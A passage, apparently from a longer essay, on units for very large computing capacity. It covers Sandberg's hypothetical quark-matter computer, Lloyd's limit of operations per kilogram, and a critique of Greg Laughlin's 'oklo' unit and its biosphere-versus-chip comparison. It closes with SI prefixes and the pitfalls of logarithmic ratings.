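Sandberg's last design, Chronos, is a ball of quark matter with a radius of 100 km that performs 10^85 operations per second. It would have a mass of about 5 × 10^35 kg, and without rotation it would be a black hole with a radius of 740,000 km. Sandberg relies on rapid rotation to prevent this. If that works, Chronos would equal 10^70 brains at 10^15 operations per second per brain.

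### Lloyd's limit for a kilogram

Counting bit operations removes the need for a brain estimate. A bit operation changes or combines single bits, for example by turning a 0 into a 1, and physics puts a limit on how many of them a given amount of energy can perform. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated this limit in 1999 for a computer that turns all its mass into usable energy:

operations per second = 4 × mass × (speed of light)² ÷ Planck's constant

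The result for one kilogram is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The calculation uses Planck's constant because a quantum system needs a minimum time to change into a clearly different state, and that time is shorter when the system has more energy.

Lloyd's limit doesn't depend on current chip design or on agreement about what a brain does. But it is so far beyond any real machine that it hardly works as a unit, since it only replaces large positive exponents with large negative ones. A computer with Earth's mass and Bostrom's capacity of 10^42 operations per second would run at about 3 × 10^−34 of its limit.

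A kilogram of matter compressed into a black hole would reach the limit. Sandberg reports that it could perform about 10^31 operations, but it would evaporate within 10^−19 seconds, releasing as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb.

Signal delay matters even in a one-litre computer. A kilogram of energy spread over that volume could store about 2 × 10^31 bits, each flipping some 2.5 × 10^19 times per second, so every bit would flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed the container. The black hole avoids this problem because a bit takes as long to flip as a signal takes to cross the hole. Two computers at the same limit can therefore work very differently, one as many parts computing in parallel and the other as a single serial processor.

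### The oklo

Greg Laughlin, an astronomer at Yale, has proposed the oklo on his blog, oklo.org, as a unit for the computing done on a whole planet. In *the singularity* (2025), he defines it as one bit operation per second for each gram of the system's mass. He says that his earlier attempts to introduce the unit did not catch on, and that planets start to get interesting above 1 oklo.

Laughlin's main example is the biosphere, which he treats as a machine for copying DNA. Living things produce about 10^18 grams of wet biomass a year. At a billionth of a gram per cell, that is 10^27 new cells. Each new cell needs a copy of about a billion base pairs (the letters of DNA), at roughly 10 bit operations each:

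10^27 cells × 10^9 base pairs × 10 bit operations ÷ 3.15 × 10^7 seconds = 3 × 10^29 bit operations per second

Earth has a mass of 6 × 10^27 grams, so the biosphere runs at 50 oklo. For artificial computing in 2025, Laughlin guesses the equivalent of 30 million H100s, including all phones and ordinary processors:

30 million × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 100 bit operations per FLOP = 6 × 10^24 bit operations per second

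That comes to 0.001 oklo, one fifty-thousandth of the biosphere's rate. Both calculations are correct, and the hardware guess is reasonable compared with Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100 equivalents for AI chips alone at the end of 2025. He labels the speed as 16-bit, but 2 × 10^15 is the H100's dense speed at 8 bits. The factor of two hardly matters here.

The figure of 100 bit operations per FLOP is more doubtful. Gurses counts at least 16 for a 16-bit FLOP, but counting logic gates gives more. The 16-bit format common in AI keeps 8 significant bits, so multiplying two such numbers by the method taught in school takes 64 one-bit products and about 56 one-bit additions. At one gate per product and five per addition, that is nearly 350 gate operations. Counting every transistor that switches would give an even higher figure. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. If a tenth of them switch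 in each cycle, at 1.8 billion cycles per second, the total is 1.4 × 10^19 switching events per second, 70 times Laughlin's figure.

Using a single conversion factor also loses the unit's main advantage, its potential to put machines of different precision on the same scale. Laughlin brings up the problem himself when he compares El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer on the Top500 list of June 2025, with a cluster that trains a model using 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The cluster averages 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 13 times El Capitan's 1.74 × 10^18 (he says 50 times). Counting every FLOP as 100 bit operations leaves that ratio unchanged, even though El Capitan's figure is for 64-bit numbers. If the cluster works at 16 bits, weighting each operation by its number of bits reduces the cluster's lead to about three times, while weighting it by the gates a multiplication needs makes El Capitan more than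 three times as fast as the cluster.

The biosphere's total depends even more on what counts as an operation. When a cell copies its DNA, the output is meant to match the input, whereas a computer usually takes some numbers and produces different ones. Copying can be counted as computation, since computers also spend much of their time copying data, but then the biosphere's copying should be compared with computers' copying. An H100 moves about 2.7 × 10^13 bits per second to and from its main memory, so 30 million of them move 8 × 10^20. At two bits per base pair, the biosphere copies about 6 × 10^28 bits per second, or nearly 80 million times as many. If only operations that change their input count, DNA copying contributes almost nothing. Laughlin's ratio of 50,000 lies between these answers because it compares the biosphere's copying with computers' arithmetic.

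His estimate of the amount of DNA is more accurate. Bacteria have much smaller genomes than he assumes, but their cells are smaller too. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* has only about five times as much DNA per gram as he estimates.

Dividing by mass causes a different problem. The table applies the unit to several systems, counting each FLOP as 100 bit operations for brains and chips, and each operation as one bit operation for Zeus.

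| System | Bit operations per second | Mass (grams) | Oklo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, artificial computing in 2025 | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^27 | 0.001 |
| Earth, 8 billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP/s | 8 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 | 0.13 |
| Earth, copying of DNA | 3 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^27 | 50 |
| Zeus, 5 × 10^40 operations per second | 5 × 10^40 | 10^28 | 5 × 10^12 |
| One human brain | 10^17 | 1,400 | 7 × 10^13 |
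| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit | 5.4 × 10^50 | 1,000 | 5 × 10^47 |

The oklo measures how densely a system computes, so finding total capacity requires multiplying by the system's mass. A single brain rates 7 × 10^13 oklo, but all the brains on Earth together rate 0.13, because the second figure includes the mass of the planet's rock. Zeus rates lower than a brain although it performs vastly more operations. The unit is useful for measuring how much of a planet has turned into computers, which seems to be Laughlin's interest, but much less useful for comparing countries or companies.

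Artificial computing would have to grow a thousandfold from its 2025 level to reach Sharma's threshold of 1 oklo, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP/s. At the 10^12 FLOP per joule that Sharma assumes, computing at that rate would take three times as much power as humanity now uses.

### When the prefixes run out

Scientists usually shorten large numbers with prefixes such as giga, for a billion. The largest official prefix is quetta, for 10^30, which an international conference adopted in 2022 along with ronna, for 10^27. These prefixes are enough for real computers. The AI chips sold by mid-2026 together perform about 66 zettaFLOP/s, where zetta means 10^21. If that total grew 2.5-fold each year, it would take another 18 years to reach one quettaFLOP/s.

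The SI prefixes, which end at quetta (10^30), aren't large enough for the machines in this section. Bostrom's computer performs a trillion quetta-operations per second, and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer performs over 10^20 quetta-operations per second. Laughlin borrows a unit from chemistry and describes 6 × 10^24 bit operations as 10 moles, since a mole is about 6 × 10^23 of anything. In practice, the prefixes stop being helpful well before quetta, because most people have to look up whether ronna is larger than yotta.

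Logarithms make such large numbers easier to compare, as in Hall's ratings and Sharma's index. On a base-10 scale, Bostrom's computer rates 42 and a brain 15, so subtraction shows that the computer equals 10^27 brains. Uncertainty is also easier to state, since Carlsmith's plausible range is clearer as 15 plus or minus 2 than as ten trillion to a hundred quadrillion. Sandberg's mistake about Zeus shows up as the difference between 49 and 40.7.

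The drawback of logarithmic ratings is that they can't be added directly. Two computers rated 42 each have a combined rating of 42.3. Averaging the ratings also gives the wrong result. The average of 13 and 17 is 15, which represents 10^15, but the average of the two underlying numbers is 5 × 10^16.

Ratings can also make market shares misleading. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, or about 9%. The corresponding ratings are 21.5 for OpenAI and 22.6 for the world, which a reader might take to mean that OpenAI had nearly all of the world's computing capacity.

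This hardly matters for planetary computers, since nobody knows their totals to within a factor of ten or needs to divide them among companies. It matters a great deal for existing computers, because doubling the capacity adds only 0.3 to a rating. A country that lost half of its chips would go from, say, 21.9 to 21.6.
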